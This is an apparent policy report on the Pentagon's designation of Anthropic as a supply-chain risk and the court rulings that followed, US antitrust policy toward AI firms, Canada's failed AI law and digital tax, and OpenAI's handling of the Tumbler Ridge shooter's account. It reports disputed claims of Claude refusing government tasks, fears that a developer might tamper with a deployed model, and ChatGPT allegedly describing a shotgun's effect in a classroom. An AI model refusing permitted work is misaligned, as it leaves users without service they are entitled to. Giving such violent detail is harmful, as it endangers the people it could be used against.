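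Many customers became worried before anyone had clarified this. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

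The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. The California court gave this little weight because it had suspended most of the measures in March. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, which suggests that the company could absorb the loss of Pentagon work and that the wider boycott was the main threat to its business. The two may be hard to separate in practice. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

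### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken them anyway.

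Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result on its own. Lin found otherwise, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

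The security argument also weakened during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

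Other officials acted in ways that were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had never explained why milder steps would not work. But she left the military free to stop buying Claude, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

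### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

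Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

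Anthropic argued that the 2018 law required some hostile intent. The majority disagreed, relying on the ordinary meanings of the law's verbs. To "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. The majority therefore focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case.

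The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Lin's account makes the incidents look less serious. She describes a refusal problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority still had a point about uncertainty, since training affects what a model will refuse to do. But that is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier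 than any other.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, concluding that Congress had aimed it at "nefarious actors" committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026) also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that Congress had different threats in mind from those the majority identified using a dictionary.

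The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since only the 2010 law requires an "adversary". Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's sweeping public orders, while the appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion. Their conflict over motive is harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day in response to the same dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed panels that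 sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In mid-November the case was still open and the designation was in force.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argues that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a use of AI, but neither has a say in Anthropic's usage policy. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, and no commander would want to depend on that call. A supplier that wins two limits may also ask for a third. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court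 arguments* (2026).

This argument gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. If all the frontier developers insisted on the same terms, they could in effect decide what the military could do with the best models. That was not the case in February, when Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could withhold its own product, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This falls well short of the "veto power" Hegseth accused it of seeking.

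The appeal to democratic control is also less convincing if the law is out of date. Congress may have left a form of surveillance legal because it was impractical before AI, in which case relying on the law would allow something that no elected body had considered. The objection to autonomous weapons was more technical, and warning a customer that a product will fail at a task does not amount to taking over military policy.

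Anthropic's side accepts that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and its lawyer argued that a government that distrusts Claude can choose not to buy it. Anthropic's side objects to the government using security powers as a punishment, because other suppliers would then have reason to accept any terms the government proposes, and contracts would no longer limit how it uses AI. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about misuse.

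"Unchecked" overstates the government's power so far. Lin blocked the widest measures, and the appeals court upheld only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic has kept its limits on use and its other customers. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have given the government much more control because it can compel a company to supply. He never carried out the threat, and neither court had to rule on it.

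The Pentagon's best reason for doing more than declining to buy Claude is that contractors could still supply it with products that contain Claude. But Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors. There is therefore strong evidence that the February orders were meant to punish Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the exclusion alone was, because the Pentagon might have wanted it even without a grudge against the company.

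### What it means for other countries

Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, and its policy for the military expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. Both sides could therefore accept the analysis of a Canadian's intercepted messages, and a win for Anthropic would not change that. If the Pentagon wins, the only limit will be US law, which protects foreigners abroad from American surveillance much less than it protects Americans.

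Hegseth's February order applied to any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military, with no exception for foreign companies. Read literally, it would have forced a British or Canadian arms maker that sells to the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, even for work for its own government. Lin suspended the order after four weeks. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon stop such a firm from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon contracts.

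Allied governments that buy Claude for their own forces have less bargaining power than the Pentagon, which persuaded Anthropic to drop all but two of its restrictions. A smaller buyer would probably have to accept the company's terms or go elsewhere. The American dispute could also change those terms, because a developer that wants Pentagon contracts must now allow any lawful use and might find it simpler to offer every government the same conditions. This is speculative, since Anthropic already sold the US government a separate version of Claude with its own policy.

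Other governments had little part in the case. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs for Anthropic from former judges and military officers, civil liberties groups, investors, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google, but none from a foreign government. Such a brief might have achieved little, because the judges were deciding what an American procurement law meant. A middle power has a better chance of influencing its own contract with a developer. It could ask for notice before the terms change or for limits on how the developer uses its citizens' data. But those clauses would not bind the Pentagon, which runs Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot see into.

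## US competition policy towards the largest AI firms

The Pentagon objected to one company setting limits on what the US government could do, but competition officials worry more broadly about the power that the largest AI firms' wealth gives them over smaller rivals, customers and government. The American lead in AI also rests on these few firms' ability to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Washington could lose ground to China if it weakens them, but they could shut out the next generation of competitors if it leaves them alone. Its choice affects how many American suppliers middle powers can choose between and who controls those suppliers.

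Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. He also wanted to stop the biggest technology companies from controlling the AI start-ups that might otherwise challenge them. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. Trump made Ferguson its chairman three days after the statement.

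### Cloud companies that finance their rivals

Ferguson was commenting on the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of how three large cloud providers financed two AI start-ups. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The agreements required the developers to spend much of this money on the investors' own cloud services, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's services, the cloud company gains a shareholding and a big customer while risking much less than $4 billion in cash. The developer gets the computing power it needs at a discount.

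All three investors also build their own AI models. The staff found that the investors could learn about a developer's finances, methods and customer usage through the partnerships, and might use this information to compete with it. Leaving a partnership could also be expensive for a developer, because of its contract or because its engineers had adapted its models to one company's chips.

The study identified these risks without showing that they had caused harm. It covered only five companies, relied on documents they had supplied by September 2024, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson voted to publish it but told readers to skip the section on possible effects or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Anthropic's position gives his caution some support, because it took money from both Amazon and Google, reportedly in return for non-voting shares, so neither could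 easily control it. Without such deals, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have afforded frontier training.

### The AI Action Plan

Concerned about too much regulation, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the FTC to review every investigation begun under President Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in IAPP's *Can consumer protection enforcement unduly burden AI innovation*. The agency also had to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any with the same effect. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) counts more than a dozen orders and similar settlements within the review's scope. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, saw the plan as a decisive turn away from oversight.

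The review's best-known result came in December 2025, when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a small company whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson had dissented when the agency brought the case in 2024, arguing that the AI industry needed room to develop.

The plan offered smaller developers some help. It proposed improving the market for computing power so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with hyperscalers, and it supported the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers access to computing power. It also encouraged open-weight models. But it did not limit what the hyperscalers could own or which developers they could finance.

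### How AI shaped the Google ruling

Meanwhile, the Justice Department was pursuing a case against Google that it had begun in 2020, during Trump's first term. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The company had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, spending more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. Rivals received fewer searches as a result, and so had less of the data they needed to improve.

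The US Justice Department wanted the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban nearly all payments for search placement. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused both requests in his September 2025 ruling in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*. His order, which lasts six years, bans exclusive contracts and requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results.

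AI chatbots played little part in the original trial but became central when Mehta considered remedies. To keep Google from repeating its methods with a new product, he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app. He also let AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity qualify for the search data, because their chatbots answer many of the same questions as a search engine. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

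Access to search results could matter a great deal to chatbot developers. A model has little information about events after its training, so developers have it look up web pages before it answers. OpenAI once asked Google for help with this, and Google declined. The government's proposed definition of a qualified competitor excludes any company that threatens US national security, which probably rules out China's DeepSeek. It does not require American ownership, so Mistral or Cohere might qualify if they sold a chatbot in the United States and planned to compete with Google in search.

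Mehta also gave AI as a reason not to ban Google's payments to companies such as Apple and Mozilla. He said AI companies were in a better position to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades. This made it "more palatable" to let the payments continue, and he was wary of handicapping Google in such a competitive field. His main objection, however, was that a ban could harm other companies. Mozilla feared that losing Google's money could put its Firefox browser out of business. Apple would probably have kept Google as the default anyway, because it considered Google the best search engine, and this would have saved Google tens of billions of dollars. Mehta offered to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

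Critics of the ruling in US v. Google think the judge expected too much competition from AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* points out that none of them has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google can offer AI to its existing users in every product it owns. Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* argues that Gemini's growth has since confirmed the danger. That growth is weaker evidence than the title suggests, since people may have switched to Gemini simply because it improved. But it does undermine the idea that chatbots will reduce Google's power, because Google could win the chatbot market itself.

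The case is now before the D.C. Circuit. Google says that people choose its search engine freely and that it faces intense competition, including from well-funded start-ups (Mulholland, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The Justice Department and the states want the payment ban reconsidered, arguing that Mehta made "one legal error" in rejecting it (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). The states say that if Google can keep paying, it will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

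The government has also failed to win break-ups in other cases. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although she had found that Google broke the law in that business too. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". His employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in both cases. The FTC also lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and has appealed. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has failed in three attempts to break up a large technology company, and trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

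### The FTC's consumer protection investigation

In 2026 the FTC began investigating frontier developers under consumer protection law rather than competition law. The investigation started in the summer and became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

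The FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day.

The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a consumer protection case like this, it has to show that a company misled its customers or exposed them to unfair harm, which a company of any size can do. It doesn't have to show that the company gained or kept market power illegally, as it would in an antitrust case. If the FTC wins, it could make Anthropic change its safety claims or safeguards, but the company would be as large as before, and Amazon and Google would keep their shares in it.

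The Action Plan's review of investigations covered only those begun under Biden, so this investigation does not necessarily contradict the plan. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is mixed, since OpenAI also received a subpoena and the FTC said it had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Trump claims the power to fire FTC commissioners at will, which puts the agency's independence in doubt and makes it hard to know whether an investigation reflects their judgement or the White House's.

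Canadian or British customers could notice the effects of the FTC investigation, because Anthropic has told investors that it might have to change the design of its models as a result, and it sells largely the same models abroad. A foreign regulator that wanted similar changes might get them without acting, or the FTC might accept less than that regulator wanted.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

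In the autumn of 2026, the largest AI developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They needed an exemption because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their position against newcomers.

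Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports their claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company would not wait for one. The consumers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and companies can say similar things in public without having made one.

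The administration's suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies if it also bound those trying to catch up. But competition discourages any one developer from pausing for safety reasons, since its customers can move to a rival that has not paused. An exemption limited to specific safety measures and supervised by a regulator would carry less risk than the broad one the companies wanted. Other countries would have no vote on either exemption, although an agreement between the companies would affect when those countries got new models.

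### Did large firms or competition create the lead?

People who want to protect large national firms point first to the cost of frontier AI. The FTC staff cite Amodei's estimate from April 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion each, and that models in 2025 and 2026 would cost closer to $5 billion or $10 billion. Only a very rich company, or a start-up backed by one, can risk that much money repeatedly. Chinese developers can also draw on state-backed funds. On this view, a court that splits up Google or cuts off its investments could help China more than it helps American consumers.

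The Justice Department itself gave some weight to this concern. It had originally asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments might have unintended consequences for AI. Mehta later refused even to make Google report new investments, because investing had nothing to do with Google's illegal conduct.

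The industry's history offers better support for competition. Google had more money and data than any start-up, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months before Google released its own chatbot. In the Google case, witnesses described companies repeatedly overtaking one another and new entrants' models reaching the top ten within about six months. Much of this testimony came from Google's side, which had an interest in making the market look competitive, but a witness from OpenAI agreed.

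Developers were competing closely on quality, but Mehta's ruling also contains figures showing that consumers used ChatGPT far more than its rivals. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 per cent of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 3 per cent for Claude. Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025 put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion and Gemini at 140 million. Most consumers stayed with the first chatbot they had tried. The market shares leave out most business and government purchases, where Claude may do much better.

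The US lead in AI seems to have come from competition between a few organisations that all had access to enormous funds. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI challenge Google, so the evidence does not show that many small firms could have done the same work. It also does not support protecting a single national champion, since a protected Google would have had less reason to hurry after ChatGPT appeared. If competition between well-funded rivals did produce the lead, the greatest danger to it would be one hyperscaler gaining control of several developers. The FTC's 2025 study found no proof that this had happened.

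### Breaking up, regulating and directing firms

A break-up creates separate owners with their own reasons to compete, so a regulator does not have to supervise every later decision. But it is slow. Six years after the US government sued Google over search, the appeal is still undecided. A break-up could also separate a developer from the profits and data centres that its research depends on. If a court separated DeepMind from Google, for example, Britain would have an independent frontier developer, but that developer would need to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere. Neither US case against Google seeks to separate it from DeepMind.

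Regulation leaves a company whole but limits what it may do, and its costs continue for as long as the rules last. Judge Amit Mehta had to set up a technical committee to help enforce his order in the Google search case, and a year later Google was still accusing the government of going beyond that order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Rules can also favour the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in 2024 that badly judged AI regulation would entrench the largest technology firms.

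The government directs a firm when it decides whom the firm serves or how the firm uses its technology. The June export order did this, and the Defense Production Act would have done so if Hegseth had used it, as he threatened. The government can also buy influence, as it may have done in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Direction works quickly and keeps the company large, which suits a government worried about China. But it does not reduce the concentration of power, because the government can then also use the company's power over its customers.

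Middle powers should therefore care which of these methods Washington uses. A break-up could give them more suppliers, and regulation could make the products safer or fairer at no cost to them. Direction makes them more dependent on the US government. Direction has also affected them most so far, since American courts have refused every break-up and the FTC has not finished its investigation.

### Does competition help foreign buyers?

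Competition has probably helped foreign buyers most by lowering prices. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and a business in Toronto generally pays the same list price as one in Texas. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Much of that fall came from better chips and smaller models, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings. Open-weight models also gave buyers an alternative if a developer charged too much.

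Prices for the strongest models have fallen less steadily. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for its Opus models from March 2024 until November 2025, when it cut both prices by two-thirds. A customer's bill can still rise after such a cut because newer models often use many more tokens on a task. Low prices may also depend partly on investors' funding and on the discounted computing power that cloud companies give their partners, and either could end.

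A foreign government can use competition between developers to negotiate terms such as where they store data and how much notice they give before withdrawing a model. It has less bargaining power when chips are scarce.

US antitrust law gives foreign buyers only indirect protection. Under a 1982 statute, it generally does not cover conduct by American exporters that harms only buyers abroad. A price-fixing agreement among frontier developers would probably hurt Americans too, so US enforcement could also help foreign buyers. An agreement to give worse terms only to foreign customers might not be covered, and those customers would then have to rely on their own countries' competition laws.

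American competitors also cannot protect a foreign buyer from the US government. In late June 2026, a Canadian company that had lost Fable 5 could not switch to OpenAI's newest model, because Washington had asked OpenAI to hold that back too.

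## Canada and Australia try to hold US technology firms to account

Any foreign government can tax an American technology company's local sales, regulate how it treats local customers or summon its executives to a meeting, but none can break the company up. Canada tried all three measures between 2022 and 2026. It proposed a general AI law that never passed, and it dropped a tax on digital revenue two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. It had more success with OpenAI, which made a set of promises two days after meeting ministers about a mass shooting. Australia had to decide how to respond to OpenAI in September 2026, when it learned that one of the company's systems had broken into a government website three months earlier.

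### Canada's general AI law

In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would mainly have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess the risk of harm or biased results, take steps to reduce it, check that those steps worked and tell the minister about any serious harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. But the bill left the government to define "high-impact" later, by regulation, so companies could not tell whether the law would apply to their products.

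OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the bill was a poor fit for it. AIDA's drafters had in mind systems with a single purpose, such as screening job applicants, but a chatbot can both screen applicants and give medical advice. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing. The amendments would also have created separate duties for general-purpose systems, which is the closest Canada has come to regulating how companies develop frontier models. Before offering such a system in Canada, a developer would have had to assess its risks, test its safeguards and try to make its output recognisable as AI-generated.

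The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* mentions complaints that the bill was vague and that the government had drafted it without consulting the public. Other critics objected that the industry minister would both promote AI companies and police them, since the proposed AI commissioner would work in his department. Large American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, told members of parliament that the bill was too vague and could burden low-risk uses. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished bill.

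AIDA failed because the Canadian government ran out of time to pass it. No American developer had refused to comply with it, and Washington had not threatened to retaliate, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a middle power can regulate frontier developers. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks it shows how hard it is to write one comprehensive law for a technology that keeps changing. This view has some merit, since the bill had been in committee for well over a year and ministers were rewriting it for products that had not existed when they drafted it. But the EU had the same problem with its AI Act and still passed it.

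Carney's government did not revive the bill. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. A year later the government published a national strategy called *AI for All*. Instead of a single AI law, the strategy calls for Canada to build its own AI capacity, legislate against specific harms and form coalitions with other countries on particular issues. David Lametti, who was justice minister when the government proposed AIDA and is now ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the old bill had been "edging more towards the European model". Critics of the new strategy say that it is largely voluntary and puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security.

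A law against a specific harm is easier to write because legislators can name the conduct they want to stop. It also requires less of a company, which then has less reason to withdraw its product. But legislators usually act after somebody has been hurt, so this approach suits fraud or child safety better than a danger that first appears in a new model.

### The digital services tax

Countries normally tax a company's profits where it has offices and staff, but a digital company can earn a great deal in a country where it has few of either. Canada planned a tax to deal with this but held off while about 140 countries negotiated a treaty on sharing the right to tax such companies. When the treaty stalled, Canada went ahead with its own digital services tax, which became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue going back to January 2022.

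Canada's digital services tax covered companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than C$20 million a year in Canadian revenue from online marketplaces, online advertising, social media or the sale of user data. They owed 3 per cent of that Canadian revenue above C$20 million. A company with C$1.02 billion in such revenue would have paid C$30 million a year, even if it made no profit in Canada. Amazon, Google, Meta, Uber and Airbnb were among the companies affected. Several of them finance frontier AI, but the chatbot subscriptions and cloud contracts that give customers access to the models would probably have fallen outside the four categories.

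Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides independent estimates to legislators, expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. Some of that would have come from Canadians, because in October 2024 Google began adding a 2.5 per cent fee to advertisements shown in Canada to cover the cost.

Democratic and Republican administrations both opposed the tax. The Biden administration opened a formal trade dispute over it in August 2024. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered three years of revenue and would have cost American companies an estimated US$2 billion. On 27 June Trump called the tax a "direct and blatant attack" on the United States and ended trade talks with Canada. On the evening of 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would cancel the payment and repeal the tax.

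The talks resumed, with both governments aiming for an agreement by 21 July. They missed that date, and on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent. Canada had given up the tax to restart the talks and received no lasting concession in return.

The sums help explain why Ottawa gave in so quickly. The tax would have raised about C$1.4 billion a year, while Canada sold the United States roughly C$550 billion of goods in 2024, about three-quarters of its goods exports. If the talks had failed and those sales had fallen by even 1 per cent as a result, exporters would have lost almost four times as much revenue as the government gained. Lost sales are not the same as lost income, but the gap is wide enough that a threat to keep the tax would have been hard to believe.

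A middle power can keep a digital tax, even though Canada retreated from its own. Britain kept its 2 per cent tax when it reached a trade agreement with Washington in May 2025. Britain sends a much smaller share of its exports to the United States than Canada does, and it had been collecting the tax since 2020. The first payment under Canada's tax fell due during a negotiation and included years of arrears, so Trump had a deadline to act before and American companies had a large sum to save.

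Digital rules have stayed on the trade agenda since then. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Brookings warned of this kind of escalation, in which a dispute about one subject spreads to the supply of AI hardware. In December 2025 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, named Canada's Online Streaming Act among the problems to settle before the United States would extend the North American trade agreement, which was due for review in July 2026.

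In June 2026 Ottawa moved to block new rules that would have made streaming companies help pay for Canadian content (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). American pressure is a plausible reason, although streaming companies had also fought the payments in Canada. If Ottawa hoped to gain American goodwill, it has not clearly succeeded. In November the Council on Foreign Relations was still describing "an ongoing trade war" between the two countries.

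### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Ten days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous year over troubling posts, some describing scenarios of gun violence. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, confirming that OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack. The company said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities earlier.

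OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter to Solomon on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned the account but did not report it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who sign up again, but the company found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

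Solomon had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, according to Global News' *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). He and the ministers for public safety, justice and culture met its representatives on 24 February. They did not discuss the details of the shooting because police were still investigating. Federal officials expressed disappointment after the meeting, and Solomon said in a statement that companies should report "credible warning signs" quickly instead of reviewing them internally when public safety is at stake, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*.

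The letter arrived two days later. In it, OpenAI committed to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, and to working with the government on the company's criteria for reporting users. OpenAI would also improve its detection of banned users who return, periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to flag possible violence, and have ChatGPT direct people in distress to local helplines. O'Leary added that under its current rules, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

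The meeting did not produce that last statement, though it sounds like the ministers' biggest success. By O'Leary's account, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". It had already stopped expecting a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a report. Ottawa can take credit for the police contacts, and probably for the promises to review thresholds and consult the government. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised over the case, and the company faces lawsuits for failing to notify the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The article says it is uncertain whether existing law required a report.

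The right reporting threshold is hard to determine. Many people write violent fiction or say things in anger that they do not mean, and a company that reports all of them will send police to the homes of people who were never dangerous. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand flagged users were planning an attack, reporting them all would produce 999 mistaken reports for each useful one. Human reviewers can reduce the number of mistaken reports, but they will still miss some attackers. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack almost eight months later.

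Ministers were also bargaining with little information. In September 2026 the American magazine *Mother Jones* published details of the alleged conversations, including one in which ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not known about those exchanges (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). The February meeting had concentrated on why OpenAI failed to call the police. If the magazine's report is accurate, ministers should also have been asking why the model gave such answers. OpenAI's letter addressed that only with a general promise about calming users down.

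### The bill that followed

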